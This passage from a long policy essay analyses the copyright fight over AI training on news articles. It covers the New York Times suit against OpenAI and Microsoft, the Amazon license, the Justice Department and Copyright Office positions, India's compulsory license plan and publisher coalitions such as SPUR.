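The choice of court carries some risk. In June 2025, two judges in the same federal district found AI training highly transformative in book authors' cases against Anthropic and Meta. Neither those rulings nor Stein's will bind another judge there. Appeals from San Francisco and Manhattan go to different appeals courts. If those courts disagree about fair use, AI companies could owe publishers for training in one part of the country but not another until the Supreme Court or Congress settles the matter.

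### The Amazon license

On May 29, 2025, the Times announced an agreement with Amazon, the newspaper's first license aimed at generative AI. It had sued OpenAI 17 months earlier. The multiyear agreement covers Times articles, NYT Cooking recipes, and sports coverage from The Athletic. Amazon may show summaries and short excerpts in products such as its voice assistant Alexa, with links to the Times's own products. It may also use the material to train its models.

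Kopit Levien told staff that the deal fit the company's long-held principle that "high-quality journalism is worth paying for". She described commercial deals and lawsuits as two ways of making sure others value the work properly. The announced terms also fit the conditions she set out in 2026. Amazon has permission to use the work and pays for it, and the Times has some control over what users see because Amazon can show only summaries and short excerpts. Since the full contract is private, outsiders can't tell how much control the Times has over training, or what happens after the agreement ends to models already trained on its articles.

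The license shows that the Times will allow AI training on terms it likes. It is questionable evidence of a market, because the Times signed the deal while suing over the same kind of use and had a strong reason to want an example of a paying customer. No later AI license has come to light, and in September 2026 PPC Land still counted only one AI company with a license from the Times.

### What the lawsuits cost

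The Times spent $3.8 million on generative AI litigation in the third quarter of 2026 (久遠, 2026, *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増*, in the Japanese trade publication Media Innovation), up from $2.4 million a year earlier (PPC Land, *New York Times adds 460,000 subscribers in Q3 2025 earnings*). That quarter ended before the Times sued Brave and SpaceXSI, so these costs will probably grow.

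The company can afford the litigation. Its operating profit for the quarter was $121.9 million, about 32 times what it spent on the litigation. Amazon's reported fee of at least $20 million a year would also more than cover legal costs at that rate. Damages could reach billions of dollars, so the litigation is worth its cost even if the chance of winning is small.

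## The case against a duty to pay

On its page about the lawsuit, OpenAI accuses the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday at the expense of progress that benefits everyone". In the company's view, the newspaper wants money for rights that copyright never gave it, and has suffered no loss that the money would compensate. The accusation is strongest against statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. It is weaker against a fee for future use, since both sides would have agreed to the price.

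### Facts, and the work of finding them

OpenAI told Stein, "Nobody owns facts, just as nobody owns language, grammar, or style." Its examples include the appointment of Gustavo Dudamel as music director of the New York Philharmonic and the battery life of the new iPhone. The effort of finding such facts doesn't confer ownership of them, because the Supreme Court held in 1991 that the main aim of copyright is to promote progress, not to reward labor.

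American law has sometimes protected that effort by means other than copyright. In 1918, the Supreme Court ruled that a news agency could not take fresh Associated Press reports and sell them as its own, because this was unfair competition. The court agreed that nobody could copyright the news itself, and OpenAI cites the decision for that point. The unfair competition ruling would be more useful to the Times, but Stein has already permanently dismissed the newspaper's claim on that ground.

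Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the book authors' case, responds to the argument that professional writing is worth more to a model than ordinary web text. It compares training a model to an English professor teaching with the poem *Thirteen Ways of Looking at a Blackbird*. Microsoft argues that the professor's use of the poem is no less fair even if the poem illustrates the lesson unusually well. If professional writing does help a model more, the company says, that is because it contains good English, useful facts and insightful ideas, none of which authors own.

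The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks usefulness alone creates a duty to pay. But training does use an author's wording, since the software compares each prediction with the word the author wrote. The companies must therefore argue that copying protected wording to extract unprotected patterns is fair use. Sulzberger's reply about facts also depends on whether such copying is fair use.

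The publishers also say that chatbot answers replace their articles. According to MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026), their motion quotes Microsoft's lead counsel, who said chatbots are "actually designed to answer your question" instead of just supplying links. OpenAI responds by citing a 2015 appeals court ruling on Google Books, a search tool that shows snippets of scanned books. The court held that copyright generally does not protect an author against losing a sale because someone found a fact in a snippet.

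If the same rule applies to news, the Times could lose many readers to chatbots that restate its reporting in new words, and have no copyright claim for the loss. For a newspaper, this may be the most dangerous part of the companies' case, because people read the news largely for its facts.

### Learning from text, and the public benefit

In its brief against the book authors, OpenAI compares a model in training to a student who takes a practice exam, checks her answers against a key and learns from her mistakes. The real exam then tests her on questions she has never seen. OpenAI similarly judges its models by how well they predict text that it kept out of the training data. It offers this as evidence that it wants them to generalize and not to memorize.

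A student owes her textbooks' authors nothing for what she later does with her knowledge, and the AI companies say the same is true of a model. The comparison is weaker for the copying itself, because she or her school probably paid for the textbooks, while OpenAI is defending copies it made without paying, although much of the text was free for anyone to read. Axios reports that the Times rejects the underlying claim that training is transformative. The Times also says that the two California rulings for AI companies do not apply to its case, because the writers who sued there did not show that AI output competed with their books.

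The companies' argument about public benefit starts from whether copyright's goal of promoting progress "would be better served by allowing the use than by preventing it", a test OpenAI quotes from a 2006 appeals court decision. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week, including for medical research, running small businesses and learning new skills. Microsoft also cites personal tutoring for students in developing countries and help for lawyers who work without charge.

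These benefits are real, but the Times can reply that a fee would not prevent the use. The benefits count against a fee only to the extent that they would be lost if AI companies had to pay for news articles or leave them out. For one newspaper, that loss may be very small, since the companies themselves say that any single work contributes almost nothing to a model.

The companies' best response is that a judge can't write a rule for one newspaper. Copyright protects a blog post from the moment it is written, just as it protects a Times investigation. Microsoft says that publicly disclosed training sets grew from 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in 2023 to about 18 trillion by late 2024. Millions of people wrote that text. They are hard to find, and there is no settled way to value each contribution. OpenAI says that negotiating over an individual work would cost far more than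 the work adds to the model. A duty to pay everyone might therefore be unworkable, even though the companies could feasibly pay the Times.

Both companies also appeal to history. OpenAI's lawyers list technologies that fair use protected, among them the videocassette recorder, internet search and services for people who cannot read print. They note that copyright owners warned such rulings would "strangle" their industries. Microsoft says the owners adapted each time they lost. But OpenAI acknowledges that courts have also ruled against new services, including one that let customers watch unlimited clips of television broadcasts and another that let people read entire books for free. Those services delivered the work itself to the public. OpenAI says its models are designed not to do this, but how often they do it anyway is in dispute.

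OpenAI also describes how the Times uses OpenAI's models, through an internal tool called ChatExplorer and in advertising and branding campaigns. Magistrate Judge Wang had earlier refused to order the Times to hand over evidence about its use of AI. According to SDNY Blog's *New York Times AI Use Not Relevant to Microsoft’s Fair Use Defense*, she found that the companies had not shown the evidence was relevant, because the fair use factors concern what the defendant did with the copyrighted work. Her ruling gives the Times a better legal answer to the charge of hypocrisy than its executives have given in public.

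### Why a company that owes nothing might still pay

By OpenAI's count, more than 20 publications had become its partners by the end of 2024, including The Atlantic, News Corp and Axios. Such agreements can give an AI company things that fair use does not, such as access to articles behind a paywall or the right to display long passages. Similarly, a critic may quote a novel without permission but might still pay the publisher for an early copy.

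OpenAI says little about what it buys, and on its page about the lawsuit it doesn't describe the money it pays its partners as a price for training. It says there that its partners use AI to reach new audiences, build new products and support sustainable journalism. Alongside these agreements, it lists its work with nonprofits, including a program announced in September 2026 to help Ukrainian news publishers use AI. In this account, OpenAI mostly supplies tools to newsrooms that were in financial trouble before ChatGPT existed.

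Some licenses do cover training, as Amazon's agreement with the Times does. Microsoft says a company may pay "simply to avoid the disruption, expense, and risk" of a lawsuit. A payment made for that reason would not be an admission that the company owes anything.

The companies also say that the existence of licenses doesn't prove that a license was necessary. Everyone who relies on fair use avoids a fee, so if the missing fee counted as harm, every fair use would be harmful. OpenAI calls the publishers' argument circular for this reason.

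The deals therefore do not contradict the legal position, but OpenAI has been slow to explain its own deals. In its September brief against the authors, it told Stein that it would address its commercial partnerships "in due course".

In response to the Times's demand for control, Microsoft told the court that publishers have "every ability to opt out of web grounding", according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026). Opting out would let the Times keep its articles out of future answers, but it would not get the newspaper paid or remove its articles from models already trained.

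### The Justice Department's statement

On September 1, 2026, the US Department of Justice backed the companies in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which covers the authors' suits as well as the publishers'. The department asked Stein to reject any argument that training language models on copyrighted text violates copyright law.

The department reasons about transformation much as OpenAI does. An article is meant to inform or entertain readers, while a developer copies it to build an interactive model, so the two purposes differ in kind. The department compares training with Google's copying of computer code for its Android phones, which the Supreme Court found fair in 2021. Google copied the code exactly, but to let programmers use their existing skills on a new kind of device. The department says that if that was transformative, so is teaching a model to recognize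 patterns.

The department then separates training from output. The same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. For example, a viewer may record a television program to watch at home, but selling the recording could be infringement. The department therefore wants courts to judge each use separately. In its view, training can't replace an article because training by itself shows nothing to the public, though a chatbot's answer that reconstructs an article might infringe. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* describes this approach as a practical rule that would considerably narrow claims about training.

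The separation of training from output is the most important part of the filing. If Stein accepts it, evidence that chatbots take readers from the Times becomes irrelevant to whether training was lawful. But the department applies it unevenly, excluding the harm that output may do while counting its benefits, such as helping people write stories and songs, in favor of training. The department relies on the Supreme Court's Google decision, which allows judges to consider the public benefits of copying. Even so, a judge who considers a model's public benefits has a reason to consider its effect on publishers too.

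The filing also leaves much of the dispute open and does not defend Browse. The department says that a few answers that reconstruct articles could not justify cutting off training or imposing massive liability for it. Under that view, the Times could not use such answers to obtain the destruction of models trained on its work, which it asked for in 2023.

### Who would gain from a duty to pay

The Justice Department warns that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford license fees, which would leave them with an "oligopoly on LLM [large language model] training". Most of the money would go to established publishers, because they own the most text. The department calls such fees "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies".

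It says that free training, by contrast, helps small publications compete. One of its examples is Andy Masley, an independent writer and former physics teacher, who used a language model in work that challenged the Times's reporting on data centers' water use. Another is a writer who generates an illustration that might otherwise have required a photographer or a license. The second example also shows what creators fear, since the photographer loses a job and, on the department's theory, has no copyright claim unless the image closely resembles the photographer's own work.

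The point about large publishers fits Sulzberger's remark that most publishers expect no significant income from AI. The point about large AI companies is less certain. A fee that rose with a company's revenue would be easier for a start-up to bear than a fixed one, but the department does not discuss that option. OpenAI and Microsoft oppose the duty even though they are among the companies best able to pay. Their opposition does not refute the department's warning, because they also face damages for past copying and might prefer free training even if fees would hold back their rivals.

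The national security argument is that the United States needs advanced AI for intelligence analysis, weapons and battlefield decisions, and that foreign adversaries want the same capabilities. A rule that makes AI much harder to develop in the United States would therefore favor countries whose companies do not reliably respect American copyright. Sulzberger replies that the country also weakens itself by giving up the protections that support its creative industries.

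The strength of the department's argument depends on the size of the burden, but the department gives no figure for it. It expressly takes no position on whether licensing is feasible, saying only that a duty to pay would at least hamper innovation. By Sulzberger's rough estimate, private investment in American AI in 2025 was about 200 times what companies paid for data. Even if payments rose tenfold, they would equal only about 5 percent of that investment. The security argument is more convincing against the Times's demands for control, because a refusal to license or an order to destroy a model could remove a capability the government wants, while a fee would only make it more expensive.

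The administration is open to licensing. Its March 2026 policy framework encourages Congress to consider letting copyright owners license their work collectively, without deciding when a license is required. The Justice Department says publishers can sell access to paywalled or real-time material even if training is fair use.

Stein does not have to follow the government's brief. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) notes that the brief is advisory and appears to be the government's first in the AI training cases. The brief's arguments may still persuade him. It also suggests that this administration is unlikely to help publishers who ask Congress for a duty to pay.

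### The Copyright Office's different answer

Another part of the federal government, the US Copyright Office, had taken a view more favorable to publishers sixteen months earlier. The office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, concluded in a May 2025 report on generative AI training that some training would be fair use and some would not.

The Office agreed with the companies that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative. But it said the degree depends partly on what the finished model does and how its maker deploys it. Under that approach, a developer that trains a model to answer questions in place of a newspaper has a weaker defense than one that uses similar training to catch spam. The Justice Department would judge training without considering what happens at the output stage.

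The Copyright Office and the Justice Department also disagree about which losses count. The Office accepted market dilution, the theory that a flood of AI-written text can damage the market for a work without copying its words. Suppose chatbots produce hundreds of accounts of the bus scandal, all in new wording, and fewer people read the original article. The Office would let a court weigh that loss against fair use. The Justice Department would ignore it because none of the accounts resembles the article's protected wording. The Department dismisses the Office's "threadbare reasoning" and says copyright has never protected authors from general competition.

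The department gives the example of the novelist Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. It says that if learning from a text and later competing with its author were a single use, Didion would have owed Hemingway something every time she published.

The Copyright Office had already rejected the comparison between training and human learning. It said that people remember imperfectly what they read, while AI developers make exact copies that a model can analyze almost instantly. Didion was also one writer, while a chatbot can write for millions of people at once. OpenAI responds to this last point by arguing that a kind of harm copyright law disregards still doesn't count when there is more of it. The main disagreement here is whether scale can change the legal answer, and the Didion example does not resolve it.

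The law professor Matthew Sag agrees with the Justice Department on both training and dilution. He points out that the California judge who suggested the dilution theory had no written arguments on it from the parties, and ruled for Meta anyway.

President Trump removed the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report appeared, and she is challenging her removal. The Justice Department, citing a 2024 Supreme Court decision, says that courts don't have to defer to her interpretation. Stein doesn't have to defer to the department's interpretation either, so each document counts only as far as its reasoning convinces him.

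### Who else has taken sides

In the 56 outside briefs that Stein admitted on November 6, both sides have support from creators and from people with technology industry experience. According to Hendrix's list, OpenAI and Microsoft are supported by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the AI image company Midjourney, the investment firm Khosla Ventures, the American Library Association, the Association of Research Libraries, the nonprofit Authors Alliance and the writer Kevin Kelly. The publishers are supported by trade groups for news, books and music, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guilds, ProPublica, the filmmaker Ken Burns, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and Jim Albrecht, a former Google news executive.

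Many of these groups have something to gain. Publishers' associations represent companies that would collect fees, and Midjourney trains its own models. The libraries, which filed jointly with the American Council of the Blind and others, have a less obvious interest. Earlier fair use rulings protected searchable collections of scanned books and services for people with print disabilities, and a ruling that narrowed fair use to help newspapers could make such projects legally riskier.

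On October 30, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 of the filings that support fair use, including the government's. Rijo notes that the selection includes no brief supporting the publishers. It also leaves out the Wikimedia Foundation's brief, which supports neither party.

The technology association argues that the copying is transformative because developers copy works to analyze them, not to give people something to read. Sag calls this kind of copying "non-expressive use" and has written about it since 2009. The concept explains why a plagiarism checker can copy thousands of student essays without infringing. The publishers reply that a plagiarism checker does not write essays, while a chatbot trained on news can answer a reader's questions about the news.

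The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that also filed in support of the companies, has argued more generally that copyright gives the most powerful companies more control instead of restraining them, and that restricting what people may train on endangers everyone's freedom to learn. This should concern anyone who hopes a victory for the Times would weaken big technology companies, since the result could be a few large publishers selling to a few large AI developers. Still, free training would not increase a small newspaper's bargaining power.

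On the other side, the talent agency Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation argue that licenses for AI training are workable. The actor Cate Blanchett and the director Steven Soderbergh joined their brief. The brief is officially neutral, but as Hendrix observes, its argument helps the plaintiffs. It challenges the companies' claim that there are too many owners to pay, because an agency or a collecting body can negotiate for thousands of people at once. Such arrangements would still leave out authors who have no representative, and those authors wrote much of the text on the web.

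## Positions between free use and individual consent

Some lawyers, governments and publishers favor arrangements that would give neither the Times nor the AI companies everything they ask for.

### Free training, with liability for copied output

Matthew Sag, the law professor who supports the Justice Department on training, thinks the department goes too far in asking courts to judge training and output entirely separately. He agrees that they are distinct uses and that each needs its own fair use analysis, but he says a developer's conduct on the output side should also influence the analysis of training. He imagines a developer who trains a model only on the Harry Potter novels and releases it to write new stories that closely reproduce J.K. Rowling's characters, settings and plots. He says it would be artificial to claim that those stories reveal nothing about the copying done to train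 the model.

On this view, AI companies can train without paying only if the finished product doesn't routinely copy. Passages that someone extracts from ChatGPT under abnormal conditions would not make the training unfair, but infringing output "in very large volumes" during ordinary use would. Sag doesn't say what volume would be too large, so the result in the publishers' case would depend on how often ChatGPT repeats articles and where a judge set the limit.

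Applied to the bus article, the position works out roughly like this:

- For training on the article, the company owes nothing, unless its model often infringes in ordinary use.
- For an answer that repeats several paragraphs, the company could owe damages.
- For an answer that reports the faulty brakes in new words, it owes nothing, because nobody owns the facts.
- For fetching the article, Sag's reply to the department gives no answer, since it does not discuss grounding. On the Wikimedia Foundation's view, a company that fetches the article and reproduces it would probably need a license.

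Companies such as Perplexity and Brave, whose products depend on fetching pages, would then have more to pay for than a company that only trains models.

The best argument for this position is practical. Sag says licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does at ASCAP, which collects fees for songwriters, but won't scale to billions. A market is forming for access to a few valuable collections, such as Reddit's, but he expects none for the trillions of tokens that a leading model needs. Charging for grounding avoids much of this difficulty, because a system that fetches an article has its web address, which the company can use to work out whom to pay.

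For a newspaper, the main weakness is that the payments would not match the losses, because a company whose model paraphrased well could take the newspaper's readers and owe nothing. The Times would also earn nothing from training on its archive, which makes up most of what it says OpenAI copied.

### A price set by law

A compulsory license lets anyone use a work by paying its owner a price fixed under the law, and the owner can't refuse. American songwriters have worked under such a rule for more than a century. Once a song is out on a record, other musicians may record their own versions for a set fee.

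India's government has the most developed plan of this kind for AI. It appears in *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), a working paper by a committee formed by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT). Most of the technology companies the committee consulted wanted a blanket exception for training, while publishers and other content businesses unanimously wanted voluntary licenses.

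The majority of the committee rejected both. An exception, in its view, would leave creators powerless to seek compensation, while long negotiations would hold back start-ups. It also rejected letting owners opt out, because small creators may not know they can, and have no way of checking whether a developer respected their choice. The plan it recommended instead has these steps:

1. A developer may train on any copyrighted work that it has accessed lawfully. Owners cannot withhold their works.
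2. The developer pays a percentage of the revenue from AI systems trained on copyrighted works. A committee appointed by the government sets the rate, and courts can review it.
3. The money goes to a single nonprofit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), which rights holders create and the government designates.
4. CRCAT passes the money to its member organizations, one for each class of work.
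5. Those organizations pay their own members, and also non-members who have registered their works.

Informist's *Govt recommends blanket licence for AI cos to use copyright protected works* (2025) reports that a company owes royalties only once it commercializes its AI tool. According to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*, the obligations are also retrospective, so a company that has already trained its models could owe money.

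Suppose a company earns $500 million from a chatbot and the rate is 2 percent, so it pays CRCAT $10 million. If half of that goes to the organization for written works, and owners have registered 5 million articles, books and posts, the average payment is $1 per work. These numbers are invented, and a higher rate or payments from many companies would raise the total. But the formula for dividing the money matters as much as the rate, because if every text counted equally, an investigation that took months would earn the same as a press release.

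The plan's great advantage is that nobody has to find or bargain with millions of copyright owners. A start-up with little revenue would pay little. A local newspaper that registered its work could collect payment without hiring a lawyer or finding a buyer.

The license's main weakness is that a committee would have to guess at a price that no buyer and seller had agreed on. Another weakness is that it covers training, while private deals are shifting toward fetching and displaying current articles. A newspaper could lose its right to refuse training, which buyers care about less and less, and still have to negotiate over the fetching and display they want.

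Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body and a member of the committee, dissented. It proposed free training on lawfully accessed material, with a machine-readable opt-out for public web pages. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) calls the committee's plan probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to pay for works used in AI. Open Future objects that only copyright owners would be paid, although AI affects far more people and institutions.

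The plan has stalled. The committee had said that a second paper, on questions including liability for infringing output, would follow in February 2026. In October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee still had not prepared it.

An Indian court has made training without payment look more secure. On July 24, 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using articles by the news agency ANI while the agency's lawsuit continues. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Bansal provisionally found the training to be fair dealing, India's counterpart to fair use. Bansal also thought building a model would be "economically unviable" if training required licenses from many sources.

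That last objection doesn't apply to the government's plan, which needs only one license. But the ruling weakens the plan politically. If existing law already lets developers train for free, the royalty becomes a new cost that Parliament would impose on them rather than a compromise over a disputed right.

Brazil is also still deciding. In June 2026, Hugo Motta, president of the Chamber of Deputies, postponed the vote on the country's AI bill. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports that the Chamber was still drafting its text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate. On August 3, an advisory council of the Brazilian Congress debated the bill, including payment to journalists and others for material that AI tools use (Senado Notícias, *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo*, 2026). Experts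 and officials there wanted the law to protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation (Senado Notícias, *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate*, 2026). That aim does not settle how much to pay or for what.

Article 15 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive gave press publishers the right to refuse online uses of their work, but it did not require anyone to pay them. Wolters Kluwer's *The Media Pluralism Paradox* argues that Article 15 has brought publishers little money or bargaining power. In France, Google responded by showing previews only for publishers that opted in, and it negotiated only after the competition authorities acted. Under earlier national laws, Google required free licenses from publishers in Germany and shut Google News in Spain. The right to refuse gives little leverage to publishers that need Google's traffic.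 Publishers may do better against AI companies that send them few readers, since they have less to lose by refusing.

Britain and Australia have moved away from letting AI companies train on copyrighted work for free, but neither has yet introduced a payment scheme. The British government proposed in December 2024 to allow training unless owners opted out. After creators objected, Parliament passed a data law in 2025 that required the government to report on AI and copyright but created no right to payment. Australia's government ruled out a free exception for AI training in October 2025 and asked an expert group to consider paid collective licensing.

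### Publishers acting together

Publishers can also try to strengthen their position without waiting for legislation. On October 12, 2026, about five weeks after Kopit Levien's statement, the Times joined the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR). The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026) reports that Agence France-Presse and The Economist joined the same day.

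The BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, Sky News and the Telegraph launched SPUR in February. It now has more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*. Granger (2026) notes in *AI doesn't adhere to borders* that the October group includes the local British site Blog Preston and a network of 120 small independent publishers.

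SPUR wants publishers to be able to see how AI systems use their work and charge accordingly. Its first standard, launched in October, gives AI companies a common format for reporting this use to publishers. Digiday's *WTF is SPUR's publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* lists the five events that an AI system would record under the version SPUR released for comment in June: retrieving an article, relying on it for an answer, citing it, displaying part of it, and a user engaging with the result, for example by clicking a link.

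These records matter because a count of visits by crawlers can badly understate use. A company could fetch the bus article once, keep a copy and use it in 50,000 answers. If it paid per visit, the Times would receive one payment. *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that David Buttle, who co-founded SPUR, wants the price to depend on use instead.

The proposal's obvious weakness is that it depends on AI companies agreeing to send the records. Microsoft attended a public event on the proposal, and some licensing start-ups have said they plan to adopt it, but neither commits a large AI developer to reporting anything. A company that believes it doesn't have to pay for the material it uses has little reason to produce a detailed record of that use, particularly while publishers are suing it.

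Some publishers doubt they need SPUR. Louis Dreyfus, chief executive of Le Monde, which already has deals with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta, asked in June what membership would add. He said collective action can make a publisher "less agile, less powerful".

Competition law limits how much further SPUR could go. American antitrust law generally forbids competing sellers to agree on prices or jointly refuse to deal with a customer, and British and European law have similar rules. The SPUR Coalition's *Frequently asked questions* describes the coalition as "not a collective licensing organisation" and says members keep full autonomy over their own commercial relationships. This structure avoids the clearest violations.

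Other plans come closer to breaking competition law. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Mediahuis joins ‘NATO for news’ AI licensing group SPUR* that SPUR will not set prices but hopes to reach a collective view on terms such as payment per crawl or per answer. Agreeing on a unit of sale is legally safer than agreeing on a price. But if dozens of publishers also agreed to block every AI company that rejected the unit, a regulator might consider it a boycott.

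The restraint reflects commercial interest as well as legal caution. Douglas McCabe, the Guardian's chief strategy officer, said that collective licensing "will minimise the outcome". That view makes sense for a publisher that can get good deals alone, as the Guardian has. A small newspaper that no AI company has approached has much less to lose from a shared price.

Other groups do bargain collectively. RSL Collective, a nonprofit with about 1,500 media members, plans to sell AI companies a blanket license to all its members' work for a single price. Publishers could withdraw particular content or decline particular buyers. The plan was not yet active when the collective's co-founder, Doug Leeds, spoke to the Reuters Institute in 2026.

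Denmark has gone furthest with collective bargaining. Nearly the whole Danish news industry negotiates through one organization, DPCMO, so OpenAI can't sign the largest publisher and ignore the others. DPCMO has not yet reached a deal with OpenAI, and it announced a lawsuit against the company in February 2026. DPCMO's chief executive, Karen Rønde, says that OpenAI and Google don't dispute having trained on Danish articles but won't pay for it. Bargaining together doesn't help publishers much if an AI company thinks it can take their articles for free.

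Governments could allow publishers to bargain together, or set the price themselves if talks failed. *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* (Singh and Scott Morton, 2025) considers limited collective bargaining and rates set by a judge or regulator as possible remedies for Google's power over publishers. In music, a federal court can already set ASCAP's fees under the settlement of an old antitrust case.

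The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) objects to using competition law to get publishers paid before courts and legislatures have decided whether AI companies infringe copyright. The objection is strong against a remedy meant only to get publishers paid. It is weaker where a dominant search company makes publishers accept AI summaries to appear in its results, because that can be an abuse of market power even if the summaries don't infringe copyright.

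### Measured against Kopit Levien's conditions

The main proposals compare with Kopit Levien's three conditions as follows:

| Proposal | Permission | Control | Fair compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free training, liability for output | Only for uses that infringe | Over copied wording, not over training | None for lawful training |
| India's compulsory license | No | None over training | Guaranteed, at a rate the government's committee sets |
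| SPUR | Each member decides | Better records, if AI companies supply them | Each member negotiates |
| RSL Collective | Yes, members can opt out | Some, by withdrawing content or declining a buyer | One price for all members' work |

Free training fails the test for the use at the center of the OpenAI case. India's plan would produce money more reliably than anything else in the table, but it fails on permission and control, and the Times would not decide whether the money was enough. The plan may still be the better offer for the many publishers that expect no significant income from AI, because a publisher loses little by giving up the power to refuse if no AI company wants to license its work.

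RSL Collective comes closer to individual consent, since its members can say no. But the Times would have to accept a single price and split the proceeds with more than a thousand others under whatever formula the collective adopted.

Of the four, only SPUR is compatible with all three conditions, which helps explain why the Times could join it while continuing to sue. Rebecca Grossman-Cohen, who leads strategic partnerships at the newspaper, said the aim was standards "not unilaterally set by tech platforms" (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). But SPUR guarantees none of the conditions. Its standards can measure use and make a license easier to write, but they can't oblige anyone to take one. If Stein rules that training is fair use, SPUR's members will have no legal claim to payment for it, and their bargaining power will come mainly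 from new articles that AI companies can't get, or can't lawfully display, without the members' cooperation.

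## Is training on news articles a transformative use?

Whether OpenAI owes the Times anything for training depends heavily on the first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the copying. If Stein finds training highly transformative, the publishers will need strong evidence of market harm to win. If he doesn't, OpenAI will have a much weaker defense for copying millions of whole articles for commercial use.

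### The Supreme Court's test

In 1984, Vanity Fair paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 so that Andy Warhol could base one illustration on her portrait of the musician Prince. Warhol made 15 other pictures from the photograph. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put one of those pictures on a cover, and Goldsmith got nothing. The foundation argued that the picture was transformative because it presented Prince as an icon rather than a vulnerable young man. In Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith (2023), the Supreme Court ruled for Goldsmith on the first fair use factor, the only one it had agreed to consider.

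The majority's reasoning amounts to a test with these steps:

1. Identify the particular use. The Court judged the 2016 magazine license and gave no opinion on whether Warhol had been free to make the pictures.
2. Compare the purpose of that use with the purpose of the original. Both images served as portraits of Prince for magazine stories about him. The difference is a matter of degree, and new meaning or style isn't enough by itself. A film adds a great deal to the novel it is based on, and the filmmaker still needs a license.
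3. Weigh any difference in purpose against the commercial character of the use.
4. If the purposes are highly similar and the use is commercial, look for some other justification for the copying. A parodist has one, because nobody can mock a song without borrowing from it. Warhol's picture did not comment on Goldsmith's photograph, and his foundation gave no other good reason for using hers.

A distinct purpose is a kind of justification for copying, because the new use adds to public knowledge without replacing the original. The copier's need for that particular work therefore matters most when the new use and the original have overlapping purposes.

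How broadly a judge describes the purposes can change the result at the second step. In a broad description, the Times and ChatGPT both inform people. A narrower one is that the Times tells readers about faulty bus brakes, while the training software measures which words tend to follow which. The Court gave no formula for choosing between such descriptions, but its own was fairly concrete, based on what each portrait was used for in a magazine.

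### Why Google could copy whole books

The precedent that helps OpenAI most is Authors Guild v. Google, the 2015 Google Books ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books without asking their authors. Anyone could search the scans and see up to three snippets for a search term, each about an eighth of a page. Google also blocked parts of every book so that users could not assemble the whole text through repeated searches.

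Judge Pierre Leval, who had introduced the idea of transformative use in a 1990 article, wrote the opinion. He held that searching for books that contain a word serves a different purpose from reading them. Google had to copy each book in full because searching only part of it would miss matches. Copying a whole book did little harm when the public could see only scattered fragments of it. Leval accepted that snippets would cost authors some sales, but he required a meaningful effect on the market before those losses would weigh against fair use.

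Like Google, OpenAI copies whole works and says the public doesn't see the copies. But Google's tool gave people information about books and often directed them to a seller or a library, whereas a language model writes its own text, which people may read instead of the originals. Leval himself said that Google's project tested the boundaries of fair use.

### Two rulings on books

Two judges in San Francisco ruled on the training of generative models, which write new text, within days of each other in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued the maker of the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of print books and downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge William Alsup considered each use separately. He found that training was fair use, as was scanning the purchased books, but that keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not. Anthropic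 later settled the claim over the pirated books.

Alsup reasoned that Anthropic had used the books to teach a model to write something different. The authors did not allege that any copy of their work had reached a user, and he said the case would have been different if they had. He also dismissed their fear of competing books, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of competing works.

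OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion* (2026) describes the company's use of news in Alsup's words, as "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". Alsup was describing the technology, but a judge applying Warhol has to assess the use, since a remarkable technology can still be used for an ordinary purpose. The slip doesn't matter much here, because Alsup separately called the training use "exceedingly transformative".

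Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria decided Kadrey v. Meta, a suit by 13 authors over Meta's Llama models. Meta, too, had taken books from pirate libraries. Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but he thought that market harm should usually decide such cases. He considered three kinds:

- Llama might repeat the books. It could not produce more than 50 words of any of them, even when experts tried to make it.
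- The authors lost the fees that Meta might have paid to train on their books. Chhabria rejected this as circular, as OpenAI does.
- Llama might flood the market with competing books. Chhabria thought this theory, market dilution, could often win.

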